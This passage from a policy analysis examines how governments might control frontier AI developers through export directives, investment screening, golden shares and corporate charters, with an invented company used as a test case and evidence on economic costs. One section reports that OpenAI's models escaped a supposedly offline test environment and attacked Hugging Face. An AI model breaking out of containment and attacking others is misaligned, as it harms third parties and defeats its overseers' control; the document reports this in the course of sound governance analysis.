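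The power applied only to foreign nationals, so Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify citizenship. A developer with citizenship checks ready could keep much of its business running under a similar order, although it would still have to exclude its foreign staff.

#### Was the directive lawful?

The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But someone using Fable 5 sees its answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the technology stretches the term considerably.

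Past practice also favours Anthropic. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think Commerce lacks that power now. The provision on military intelligence also fits Lutnick's order poorly, because it concerns particular countries and the order covered foreigners from everywhere.

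The best argument for Commerce is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Access to the answers may therefore give away part of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues against this that, under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though an expert could laboriously work out its source code.

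Anthropic complied without suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a court on 23 June to strike the order down, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. No ruling on the merits was publicly known by late October, and a court might find the case moot.

The directive is therefore good evidence of what the US government can do quickly, but weaker evidence of what it may lawfully do. CFIUS could not have produced the same result, because the danger did not come from a foreign investment. A golden share could have done so only if Anthropic's charter already gave the government a veto over releases or a right to order the withdrawal of a model already on sale.

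### Purchasing and requests for staged release

The Pentagon had already used its position as a customer to put pressure on Anthropic. In February 2026, it designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such a designation can cost a developer military sales and business with defence contractors. It does not stop the developer from releasing a model to everyone else, and a company with enough other customers may accept the loss rather than comply.

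Just Security notes that the designation made some people suspect that Commerce had singled out Anthropic in June. Anthropic's claim that rival models could do the same things makes the suspicion understandable, but it does not prove Commerce's motive.

OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, without being ordered to. On 26 June it gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step towards wider availability. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. The request influenced when the model was released and who could use it first, which a company normally decides for itself.

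The request fitted an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary system under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted early users. It expressly rules out a mandatory licence for AI models.

But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its own models. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, he answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that hears this has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary review. It is unclear how much the threat influenced OpenAI, since the company also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the administration.

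### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (AP, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

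The accord gives the government no shares, veto or power to review transactions. It could still make other powers more useful if auditors uncover problems and officials learn of them before a release.

If a company ignores the accord, officials would have to find some other law to use against it. Anthropic's June promises have more force, because Lutnick has said breaking them could bring back the licence requirement.

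## Which decisions of a frontier AI developer would each approach reach?

A golden share could give a state a veto over most of the important decisions at a frontier AI developer, including when to train or release a model. Investment screening mainly covers who owns the developer and who may use its technology. Neither would stop researchers from resigning or thieves from copying the model weights.

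### Ten events at one company

Tarnbrook is an invented company that trains frontier AI models and does no defence work. Its founders own 30%, domestic investors own 62%, and the investment fund of a foreign state outside the EU owns 8% without a seat on the board. To test each law on a domestic company, Tarnbrook is treated as British under the UK Act, Italian under golden power and American under CFIUS. The fund has only 8% and no special rights, so its stake probably gives none of the three governments grounds for review.

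The table shows where each government could block an event or attach conditions to it, assuming no conditions from an earlier deal apply. The golden share in the table is well drafted and covers large shareholdings, moves abroad, the weights, the choice of chief executive, large training runs and releases.

| Event | UK Act | Golden power | CFIUS | Golden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign fund rises to 26% | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the fund stays passive | Yes |
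| A domestic rival buys control | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The headquarters move abroad | Only if a new parent company acquires the shares | Yes, if the registered office leaves the EU | No | Yes |
| Tarnbrook licenses its weights to a foreign company | Yes, but Tarnbrook need not notify | Yes, if the licensee is outside the EU | Only if the deal transfers a business | Yes |
| Key staff leave together for a competitor | No | No | No | No |
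| The board replaces the chief executive | No | No | No | Yes |
| A very large training run starts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tarnbrook releases a dangerous model | Doubtful, and only if it publishes the weights | Arguable, and only if it publishes the weights | No | Yes, before the release |
| Tarnbrook refuses a government request to pause | No | No | No | Partly |
| Someone steals the weights | No | No | No | No |

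The golden share covers seven of the ten events and part of another. The UK Act and golden power each cover three or four, and CFIUS usually covers only one.

### Purchases and moves abroad

The screening laws would apply at different points as the fund's stake rose to 26%. Italy would require a filing at 10% and more filings as the stake grew, while the UK would require one only when it passed 25%. A fund that stopped at 24% would not have to notify the UK government, although ministers could still call in the purchase if it brought material influence. For CFIUS, the fund's rights would matter more than the size of its stake. The committee could review a fund with 26% and a director, but a fund that accepted no director, vetoes or technical information could argue that it was passive. Officials would have good reason to doubt this, because Tarnbrook's managers would be unlikely to ignore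 a state with a quarter of the votes.

Only British ministers could review the domestic rival's purchase of Tarnbrook, unless Tarnbrook did serious defence work. In the AI sector, Italy screens buyers from outside the European Economic Area, but its article on defence covers all buyers. The British government would still have to find a risk to national security, and might find one if the rival protected its own models badly. A merger that left the country with one developer instead of two would probably be a matter for competition law.

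Moving the headquarters is harder to classify. If Tarnbrook's managers simply relocate, nobody acquires anything, so neither the UK Act nor CFIUS applies. To change a British company's legal home, its owners would usually create a foreign parent and transfer the shares to it. That transfer is a trigger event even if the same people own the new parent, but ministers would have to explain what new risk it creates.

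If Tarnbrook were American, it could use the same method with little risk of CFIUS intervening. A company registered abroad does not normally count as a foreign entity if Americans ultimately own most of its equity, and Tarnbrook's founders and domestic investors own 92%.

Italy has the clearest power over a headquarters move, because Decree-Law 21 lists moving a registered office abroad among the resolutions the government can review. For an AI company, the rule covers moves out of the EU. But Tarnbrook could keep its registered office in Milan while its research managers moved to California. A golden share could cover both kinds of move if it defined headquarters by where senior staff work as well as by the registered address.

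### Licences and releases

Both the UK and Italy could stop Tarnbrook from licensing its weights to a company outside the EU. Tarnbrook would have to notify the Italian government of the licence, but British officials might learn of it only after the licensee had the weights.

Even in Italy, Tarnbrook could dispute the duty to file if it gave the licensee a copy of the weights and kept full use of them itself. Golden power covers acts that change the ownership, control, availability or use of a strategic asset. An exclusive licence clearly does this, but for a shared copy Tarnbrook's lawyers could cite the *Cedacri* judgment, in which the Council of State read the list of covered acts strictly. The government would answer that the weights had become available to a foreign company, and it would have a fair chance of winning, since the Lazio court upheld the veto of Manta's joint venture in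 China.

If Tarnbrook releases a dangerous model by keeping the weights and letting customers send it questions, no investment screening law gives the government a realistic way to object. Customers receive answers, but nobody gains an interest in the company or its technology.

Publishing the weights is closer to granting a licence, because anyone can then download and use them. On a literal reading of the UK Act, each company that downloads them gains the right to use an asset, which is a trigger event. Ministers could try to call in the release while Tarnbrook was still planning it. But they would be using a law about acquisitions to stop a publication with no particular acquirer, and a court might well refuse to apply the law that broadly. The Italian government has a better argument, since publication plainly changes the availability of the weights, though *Cedacri* would again help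 the company.

All these powers, including the golden share, work only before a developer publishes a model's weights. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, points out that after publication supervisors have no single company to oversee.

### Staff, pauses and theft

Researchers are not assets under any of the three screening laws. If a competitor hired Tarnbrook's whole training team, British ministers could review any technology licence that came with the hires. Italian ministers could review a sale of the team's work as a business unit to a buyer outside the EU. Neither government could review the resignations. A golden share would not prevent them either, because it limits what the company may do, and resigning is the employee's decision.

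Replacing the chief executive is a company decision, so a golden share can cover it. The screening laws cover it only after an earlier deal. At Pirelli, renewing the shareholders' agreement triggered screening, but Tarnbrook's shareholders have no such agreement to renew.

Even a government with a golden share would find it hard to make a developer pause, because a company that carries on as before makes no new decision to veto. The government could refuse consent to Tarnbrook's next large training run or its next release, but it could not stop a run it had already approved unless the articles let it withdraw consent. Drafters could deal with this by splitting consent into stages, so that a four-month run would need fresh approval every month.

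Neither approach covers the theft of weights itself, because a thief would not seek consent. But a government can make theft less likely. After the fund's rise to 26%, any of the three could require stronger security as a condition of approval, but only against the risk that the fund creates. A golden share could prevent Tarnbrook from storing the weights at sites that officials had not approved, regardless of who might steal them.

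### Why golden power falls in between

Italy's golden power is a screening law, but a company's own resolution can trigger it, as with a golden share. An Italian government could therefore stop Tarnbrook from moving its registered office or transferring its weights, even if nobody bought a share.

The resolution must still change something about a strategic asset, such as its ownership, control or purpose. A larger training run at Tarnbrook would not qualify, because the company would be using its chips and research for the purpose they already served. Appointing a new chief executive would not qualify either, because the company would still own and control the weights, even though the new executive would gain authority over them. Golden power therefore covers decisions about who has the technology, but not most decisions about what the company does with it.

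Italy could narrow this gap without taking a share in any developer by requiring AI developers to file annual plans for buying computing power, as network operators already do for 5G equipment. Ministers could then learn of a very large training run months ahead and attach conditions to the contracts for its computing power. Such a rule would give the state much of the control over training that a golden share offers, and it would apply to every developer.

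### What would an AI golden share contain?

OpenAI has already written consent rights of this kind, though a nonprofit holds them. Its business is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares in it called Class N. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) lists six matters on which the company needs the Foundation's written approval:

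- amending the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- changing its public mission;
- selling the company or its material assets;
- issuing more Class N shares;
- creating other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for ordinary voting shares, including those issued in acquisitions;
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N rights.

These rights protect the Foundation's control, and none specifically covers training runs or releases. U.S. Steel's charter focuses instead on operating decisions, with detailed vetoes over plants, pay and prices. A golden share in an AI developer would need both kinds of clause. It might require the state's consent for the following decisions.

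| Decision that needs consent | What the drafters must define | How the company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Letting anyone hold more than 15% or take control | When investors are acting together | Give an investor influence by contract |
| Moving the legal home or main research site abroad | Which site is the main one | Move staff a few at a time |
| Selling, licensing or publishing the weights, or storing them at an unapproved site | Which models the clause covers | Share the training methods instead |
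| Starting a training run above a set amount of computing | How to count several linked runs | Split the run, or improve a finished model more cheaply |
| Releasing a covered model or using it widely inside the company | Which tests the model must pass | Call the new model an update |
| Appointing the chief executive or head of security | How long an acting appointment may last | Give the real authority to someone else |
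| Changing these clauses or moving covered work elsewhere | Which subsidiaries and joint ventures count | Pay an independent company to do the work |

A developer's charter should also set a deadline for the government's answer and list the grounds for refusing. The U.S. Steel charter does neither. A developer needs these terms more than a steelmaker does, because it can lose its lead over a rival during a month's delay.

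#### A veto cannot order work

A government may want Tarnbrook to repair a dangerous fault, help defend a hospital's computers or keep a service running, but refusing consent achieves none of these. A veto over releases comes too late if the faulty model is already on sale.

A golden share could let a minister require safety measures as well as veto decisions. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee already has a similar power. It can require the company to take measures that reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. If a minister had this power, the articles would have to set its limits.

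A state can also make a decision more expensive instead of forbidding it. The US government's investment in Intel includes such a term, according to Straight Arrow News' *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. If Intel gives up majority control of its chip manufacturing, the government may buy another 5% of the company. A similar term could discourage Tarnbrook from moving its research abroad. It would be a poor way to prevent a dangerous release, because a company expecting large profits from the model might release it anyway.

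#### The state needs information and experts

A minister asked to approve a training run has to predict what the model will be able to do, which even its developers may not know. Without independent advice, the minister could only trust the company or refuse every request.

The California agreement requires senior people from OpenAI's business to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The office can hire experts to review major transactions, such as a change of control, and the OpenAI Foundation must pay reasonable costs. The chair of the safety committee may attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive, including any information on safety and security. A state with a golden share could ask for an observer with the same rights.

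An observer also needs a standard to measure the model against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI is much less specific about measurement methods, thresholds and assessors than about matters such as overriding state laws. Somebody would have to settle those details before a veto over releases could work predictably.

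Expertise is scarce even inside the companies. When Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, he wrote that he hoped to provide expertise and assistance. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he also argued that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. A government could not do this if it depended on the company's account of its own models.

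#### Many decisions never reach the board

A golden share works best on decisions a company records in a formal resolution, such as a merger. But much of the risk at an AI developer comes from decisions by engineers and team leaders, such as how to isolate a test or which internal tools a model may use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models, warned that frontier developers already used systems internally, sometimes long before releasing them, and might one day keep their best systems entirely to themselves, partly to automate their own research. A veto that covered only public releases would not apply to such a model. The outline above therefore includes internal use, but only when it is wide, because a company cannot ask a minister's permission for every experiment.

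During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's safety committee already had the power to halt releases, but the attack happened before any release. A veto over the decision to run the test might have helped only if someone had told the veto's holder that the environment was insecure.

Tarnbrook's drafters could respond by requiring government consent to the company's security and testing rules instead of to each test. The government would then approve one document a year, and breaking the rules would breach the articles. Officials would still need inspectors to find out whether engineers were following the rules.

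### Where would the share sit?

#### OpenAI

Delaware and California have already gained lasting influence over OpenAI's structure without taking a share. OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Both could therefore contest the plan, and OpenAI changed it.

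In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan, subject to conditions. The process resembled investment screening because a transaction gave officials leverage and the conditions continue after the transaction. But the officials were using charity law, so they could act without a foreign investor being involved.

Under the conditions, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It owned only about a quarter of the business after the restructuring (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), so its control comes from the Class N shares. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) states that on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety committee is part of the Foundation.

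The attorneys general have no veto themselves. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, weakening the Class N rights, or moving either headquarters out of the state. If the attorneys general object, they have to go to court, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both reserved the right to do so. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares.

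As at Pirelli, where the Italian government strengthened Camfin, the officials relied on a private body to exercise control. The Foundation is a less independent check than Camfin was. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board: Christiano and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. To block a plan, the other nine would have to vote against something they may have supported as company directors. Delaware required at least two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, so the attorneys general accepted this weakness when they set the conditions.

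After the Hugging Face attack, both states used their ordinary legal powers. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls. A successful lawsuit could change how OpenAI runs its next test, but California sued months after the test that went wrong.

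A government that wanted a golden share in OpenAI would have to get it from the for-profit company, because the Foundation has no shares to issue. The company would need the Foundation's approval to create a golden share that carried a vote on directors. A share with only operational vetoes might not need that approval, but the Foundation could still argue that it harmed the Class N rights. So the government would probably have to bargain with the Foundation as well as the company's investors. Alternatively, the government could seek a seat on the safety committee, which already has the power to halt releases, although the other members could outvote its representative.

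#### Anthropic

Anthropic already has two special classes of stock that carry large powers but have no economic value, as golden shares usually do. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T stock and can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes both classes.

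When Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees could elect one of five directors, rising gradually to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

The trustees can change who sits on the board but cannot veto a particular training run or release. They also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If they disagreed with a release, they would have to replace enough directors to reverse the decision, and the model might be public by then. An appointment right is better suited to changing a company's general direction over several years.

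The trust may also be less secure than its majority suggests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Before the filing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders do this, and assumed that any such mechanism was in the unpublished trust agreement. A state should therefore put its rights, and every way of ending them, in the public charter.

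A government golden share in Anthropic would most naturally be another special class of share in its charter. Shareholders normally vote on charter changes, so the founders' 50.1% would make their agreement close to essential. This could change as founders leave. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which covers the final terms after the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, reports that a 450-day period begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. At the end of that period, the company buys back the Class F share for nothing. Ordinary shareholders would then gain the deciding votes on general matters, while the trust would keep its majority on the board.

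The state could instead ask to choose a trustee. That would be less visible to investors, but the government would have chosen only one member of a body that acts through directors. Taking over the Class T stock would give the government too much control, because it would then choose most of the board. Even then, it could not simply give the directors orders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, they would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to it.

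#### Developers inside larger groups

A golden share in Google DeepMind's British company would leave its parent, Alphabet, free to move development of the next model to a team in California. China's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary has the same limitation.

A golden share in Alphabet would be harder to avoid, but every Alphabet investor would then own stock in a company subject to a government veto, even though the veto covered only part of its business. In any case, the British government could not impose a golden share on an American parent company.

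The best compromise is probably a golden share in the subsidiary combined with a contract that binds the parent. Alphabet could promise not to train or release a covered model anywhere in the group without the same consent that DeepMind would need. EP Group gave the British government similar undertakings when it bought Royal Mail, although they covered far simpler matters. If Alphabet broke the promise in California, British ministers would have to sue for breach of contract, and the clause in DeepMind's articles would be of little help.

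### Proposals for state powers in AI companies

The idea of a golden share in an AI developer predates the current American debate. The 2023 paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggested one that could outvote all other shares. A trust with no owner would hold it, and a committee of the public would govern the trust. The company's stakeholders might elect the committee, or organisers might choose a representative sample of the public at random.

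Giving the share to citizens chosen by lot keeps it away from ministers, who might use it for political ends, but the citizens would depend heavily on expert advice. A share that outvotes all others is also far more powerful than a veto over named decisions, because its holders could decide anything that shareholders may decide. Under the usual rules, they would still act through a board, so they could more easily remove the directors who approved a dangerous training run than stop the run itself.

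The American proposals of 2026 are mostly about ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50% of AI companies and seats on their boards, as Chivers reported. A holder of half the votes could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, and the board seats would let officials take part in management. OpenAI's plan for a 5% stake would bring no veto by itself. The plan grew out of a "Public Wealth Fund" that the company proposed in April, according to the American Action Forum.

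Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues for small, non-voting public stakes. Companies would give the state these stakes in return for public computing power, contracts or energy, and the profits could pay for retraining or for access to AI in schools. Kalash treats national-security vetoes as one of the steps by which nationalisation begins. The warning is reasonable, but a state that can only refuse consent does not yet run the company or receive its profits.

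#### Objections

Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, opposed the Sanders bill but accepted that it appealed to some conservatives. The R Street Institute argues more broadly from history that government ownership of important technology companies leads to stagnation, favouritism and weaker competition. However, it uses "golden share" to mean a partial equity stake. Evidence about equity does not transfer directly to a share with no economic value, which gives officials less reason to favour the company over its rivals. Officials could still show favouritism by approving one developer's release quickly and delaying another's.

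The Hindustan Times editorial *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* predicts that politicians will interfere whenever a company's decision becomes controversial. It cites France, which used its stake in the carmaker Renault to prevent plant closures. The pressure over Granite City showed that this objection applies to golden shares as well as equity. A narrow list of vetoes with stated grounds for refusal would reduce the danger, but a minister could still find a security reason to delay a model the government disliked.

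A financial stake would also give the government a conflict of interest when it set safety rules or considered limiting a release. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge raised this objection, according to The Next Web, and so did Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). This is a good reason to keep a veto separate from any claim on profits. If a state wants both, it could hold the stake through an independent fund and give the veto to officials who are not responsible for the fund's returns.

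Anthropic has proposed a statutory system of government testing instead, modelled on American aviation regulation. One law could cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, so the government would not have to negotiate separate terms for three very different corporate structures or settle which company in a group should issue a golden share. But officials would need much the same tests and technical staff to run this system as to use a veto over releases.

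## What does each approach cost, and what limits the government that uses it?

Screening laws reduce foreign takeovers and tend to lower the value of the companies they cover. The evidence on golden shares is older and more mixed. Nobody has found a good way to measure how much security a country gains in return, and none of the studies below looks at a frontier AI developer.

### What does screening cost?

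Economists mostly use two methods. An event study measures how share prices moved in the days around an announcement, after adjusting for the movement of the whole market. A difference-in-differences study compares how companies covered by a law and companies not covered by it changed after the law took effect.

In 2014 France gave its government a veto over foreign takeovers in energy, water, transport, electronic communications and public health, which together contain about 30% of listed French companies. Frattaroli (2019), in *Does Protectionist Anti-Takeover Legislation Lead to Managerial Entrenchment?*, found that protected companies became substantially less likely to be takeover targets, and that their shares did worse than those of unprotected companies around the time the veto was announced.

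Frattaroli found no change in investment, employment, wages or profitability, even though managers who don't fear a takeover might run a company for their own comfort. Boards may have guarded against this, since the part of chief executives' pay that came in shares and similar instruments rose by 8.4 percentage points, according to the journal version (2020). He attributes the fall in value to the law, which made shareholders less likely to receive a takeover offer, usually at more than the market price.

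In *Financial Protectionism, M&A Activity, and Shareholder Wealth*, Godsell, Lel and Miller studied the 2007 US law that strengthened CFIUS. Foreign takeovers of affected companies fell by 68% relative to unaffected ones, and the affected companies lost between 1.12% and 2.15% of their value on average. SMU's *The Cost of Financial Protectionism* (2018) puts that loss at $24.9 billion to $47.9 billion over one three-day window. In separate work, Godsell found that managers of affected companies also made more inefficient investments after the law, which contradicts the French result.

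The final rules under the 2007 law took effect in November 2008, during the financial crisis, so their effect is hard to isolate. Capkun and Grazioli (2024), in *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment*, avoided this problem by studying 23 cases between 2008 and 2019 in which opposition from CFIUS stopped the purchase of a listed American company. The target's shares fell by about 6% within days, as expected when a bid collapses. Shares in the rest of its industry fell by 3% over a month and 9% over six months, although many other things can move share prices in that time.

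Capital spending in those industries then fell by about 20%, but the fall was statistically significant only among companies that already had difficulty raising money. A leading AI developer with plenty of willing investors might therefore lose little, while a start-up trying to finance its first large model could lose much more.

*Mild Deglobalization* (Eichenauer and Wang, 2024) uses data from 43 countries from 2007 to 2022 to compare sectors before and after a country began screening them, with unscreened countries and sectors as controls. The number of cross-border deals in a newly screened sector fell by 11.7% to 16%. The effect faded after two years, but deals did not later rise to make up for the drop, so some apparently never happened. Purchases of less than half a company fell, while purchases of larger stakes rose. The drop in smaller purchases matters for AI developers, which often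 raise money by selling minority stakes.

Eichenauer and Wang could not tell how much of the fall came from dangerous buyers staying away, as the law intends, and how much from harmless buyers avoiding legal costs and delay. They also cite a study of 17 OECD countries that found no fall in foreign equity investment.

#### Start-ups and venture capital

The evidence closest to AI comes from start-ups in sensitive technologies. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) reviews research on the 2018 law that let CFIUS examine smaller investments. In the affected industries, the number of American start-ups funded by Chinese venture capital firms fell by about 39% relative to other industries, and the total number of start-ups that received venture funding fell by 10%.

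Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds before the law, so losing 39% of that activity would directly explain a fall of roughly 4%. Much of the remaining fall seems to have come from their American partners. US venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their American investments by about 29% compared with their investments abroad. Start-ups that raised their first funding after the law were also less innovative on average.

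Paine and colleagues use the American company Kateeva to show why it is hard to decide whether to block a foreign investment. Kateeva, which made printers for manufacturing display screens, struggled to raise enough money in the United States to expand. In 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two display manufacturers. Its founders and senior engineers later began to leave, and important operations and intellectual property appeared to move to China. Blocking the investment might have kept the technology in the United States, but it might also have left Kateeva without the money to develop it.

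### What do golden shares cost?

Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study for the European Commission, compared six companies in which the state held special rights, including Volkswagen and BAA, with similar companies elsewhere. Some of the six did worse, especially in their operations, but others did better on some financial measures. Oxera called the results inconclusive, partly because the comparison companies had different regulators or still had state owners.

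Its evidence from British electricity and water companies is stronger. When the government gave up the golden shares that capped holdings at 15%, bidders soon offered large premiums, and the first offer for a water and sewerage company came within two months. Share prices rose across both sectors, not just at the companies receiving bids. Investors evidently thought the caps had been costing them money. But the caps blocked large shareholders, so these results are weak evidence of the cost of a veto over, for example, the release of an AI model.

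*Reluctant privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2006), however, found that greater government control did not reduce the market value of privatised companies. Another version of the paper covers 141 companies in OECD countries between 1996 and 2000. The measure of control combines large shareholdings with special powers. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2009) reports that governments in common-law countries typically relied on golden shares, while those in civil-law countries tended to keep large stakes. The overall result could therefore hide a cost specific to golden shares.

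Morresi and Nobili (2013) found that in Italy, handing full control to private owners was the most important factor in how profitability and efficiency changed after privatisation. That fits Oxera's view that partial control has a cost. But governments tend to keep golden shares in monopolies and defence suppliers, which might perform differently from other companies even without them.

### Do these powers improve security?

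Share prices and investment figures cannot show whether a blocked buyer would have stolen anything, or how many hostile investors the law deterred from making an offer.

Paine and colleagues describe indirect evidence that the danger is real. After foreign companies invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015, patenting in the same technology rose in the investors' home countries. The effect was two to three times larger than average for Chinese investors. After the 2018 law, Chinese biotech companies fell further behind American companies that shared their investors. Screening therefore probably slowed some transfers of knowledge, but slower drug development in China does not necessarily make the United States safer.

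Estimates of the right policy depend heavily on how much harm leaked knowledge is assumed to do. In one model that Paine and colleagues discuss, higher barriers to foreign corporate investors are justified if leaks cost the country the equivalent of 2.3% of GDP, a figure based on past American spending on nuclear deterrence. If the cost is more modest, lower barriers are better. In *Who Can Control Our Firms?*, Adão and Kooi (2026) make a theoretical case for regulating foreign ownership because private companies do not consider how it affects bargaining between governments in a crisis. This reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose models ran a country's public services, but nobody has measured the risk.

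### Will a government use its power too little or too much?

A state might acquire a veto and never use it. Suppose the tax office and the armed forces both rely on models from Tarnbrook, the invented developer. If ministers block its next model, they also deny their own departments an upgrade. They may also lack the experts to challenge Tarnbrook's safety tests, or fear that a foreign rival will overtake the company. If the state owns part of Tarnbrook, it loses money whenever it slows the company down.

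*A Controlling Interest* (Pandya, 2026) notes that the US government blocked or unwound only one transaction in the first 36 years of CFIUS screening. That was in 1990, when President George H. W. Bush ordered the sale of an American aerospace manufacturer. The count leaves out investors who withdrew under pressure, so it makes CFIUS look more restrained than it was.

The opposite fear is that ministers will use the power to benefit their party or themselves. Of the 23 failed purchases that Capkun and Grazioli studied, 19 came during or after the 2016 presidential campaign, although the 2007 law was in force throughout. Chinese buyers were involved in 21 of the 23. This could reflect a greater threat, more protectionist politics or both. Chen and colleagues (2020), writing in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, report that CFIUS treated Chinese buyers unfairly. President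 Trump blocked the sale of Lattice Semiconductor to a Chinese-backed fund in 2017, and the company's chief executive called it "a political decision". Neither source is neutral, but the statute gives outsiders little they could use to prove either wrong.

Companies can also misuse investment screening. Paine and colleagues warn that an industry may lobby for protection on security grounds when it mainly wants less foreign competition. An AI developer could do this by describing a rival's investors as a threat.

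Abuse of a golden share would be more dangerous at a frontier AI developer than at a steelmaker. A president who misuses a veto over plant closures may keep an inefficient mill open to win votes. With a veto over model releases, a president could demand that Tarnbrook drop its limits on domestic surveillance, or let only the government use its best model. Anthropic lost military business when it refused to drop similar limits in February 2026. If the government had held a golden share with this veto, it could have responded by barring Anthropic from releasing its next model to anyone.

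Screening gives a government fewer opportunities for this kind of pressure, because the government can use it only once there is a deal to review. This limit is otherwise the main weakness of screening, but it is a protection if the government is abusive.

### Which safeguards limit each power?

The table compares U.S. Steel's charter of June 2025 with the three screening systems.

| Safeguard | U.S. Steel golden share | UK Act | Golden power | CFIUS |
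|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None for refusing consent | A statement by ministers, but no definition of national security | Listed sectors and a threat of serious harm | National security, loosely defined |
| Reasons | None required | A short public notice of each final order | Given in the decree | Unclassified evidence for a company that stands to lose property |
| Deadline | None | 105 working days at most, unless the parties agree to more | 45 days | 120 days, unless the parties refile |
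| Court review | Untested | Judicial review | Administrative courts | Fair procedure, but not the president's decision |
| Report to the legislature | None in the charter | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, with a public version |
| Expiry | None for the share; some vetoes end between 2027 and 2035 | Only if the order sets a date | Only if the decree sets a date | When the threat no longer justifies the condition |
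| Who decides | Trump by name, then two departments | A minister | The cabinet | The committee and the president |

The deadlines leave out time when a review is paused.

The golden share looks much worse, but mostly because of its drafting. Belgium's golden shares had the safeguards that this one lacks, and according to ECGI they were among only two arrangements that survived across 18 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In the Volkswagen case, the Court treated even rights the government had never used as a restriction on investment, which makes sense because an investor has to consider what the holder might do later.

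Giving the power to an office is safer than giving it to a named person, because an office passes to a successor and usually comes with civil servants, records and legal duties. The protection is still weak if one minister can act alone, as the Commerce Secretary did against Anthropic in June 2026. Requiring two departments to agree would make it harder to use the power for a personal vendetta, but it would also slow the response to a dangerous model.

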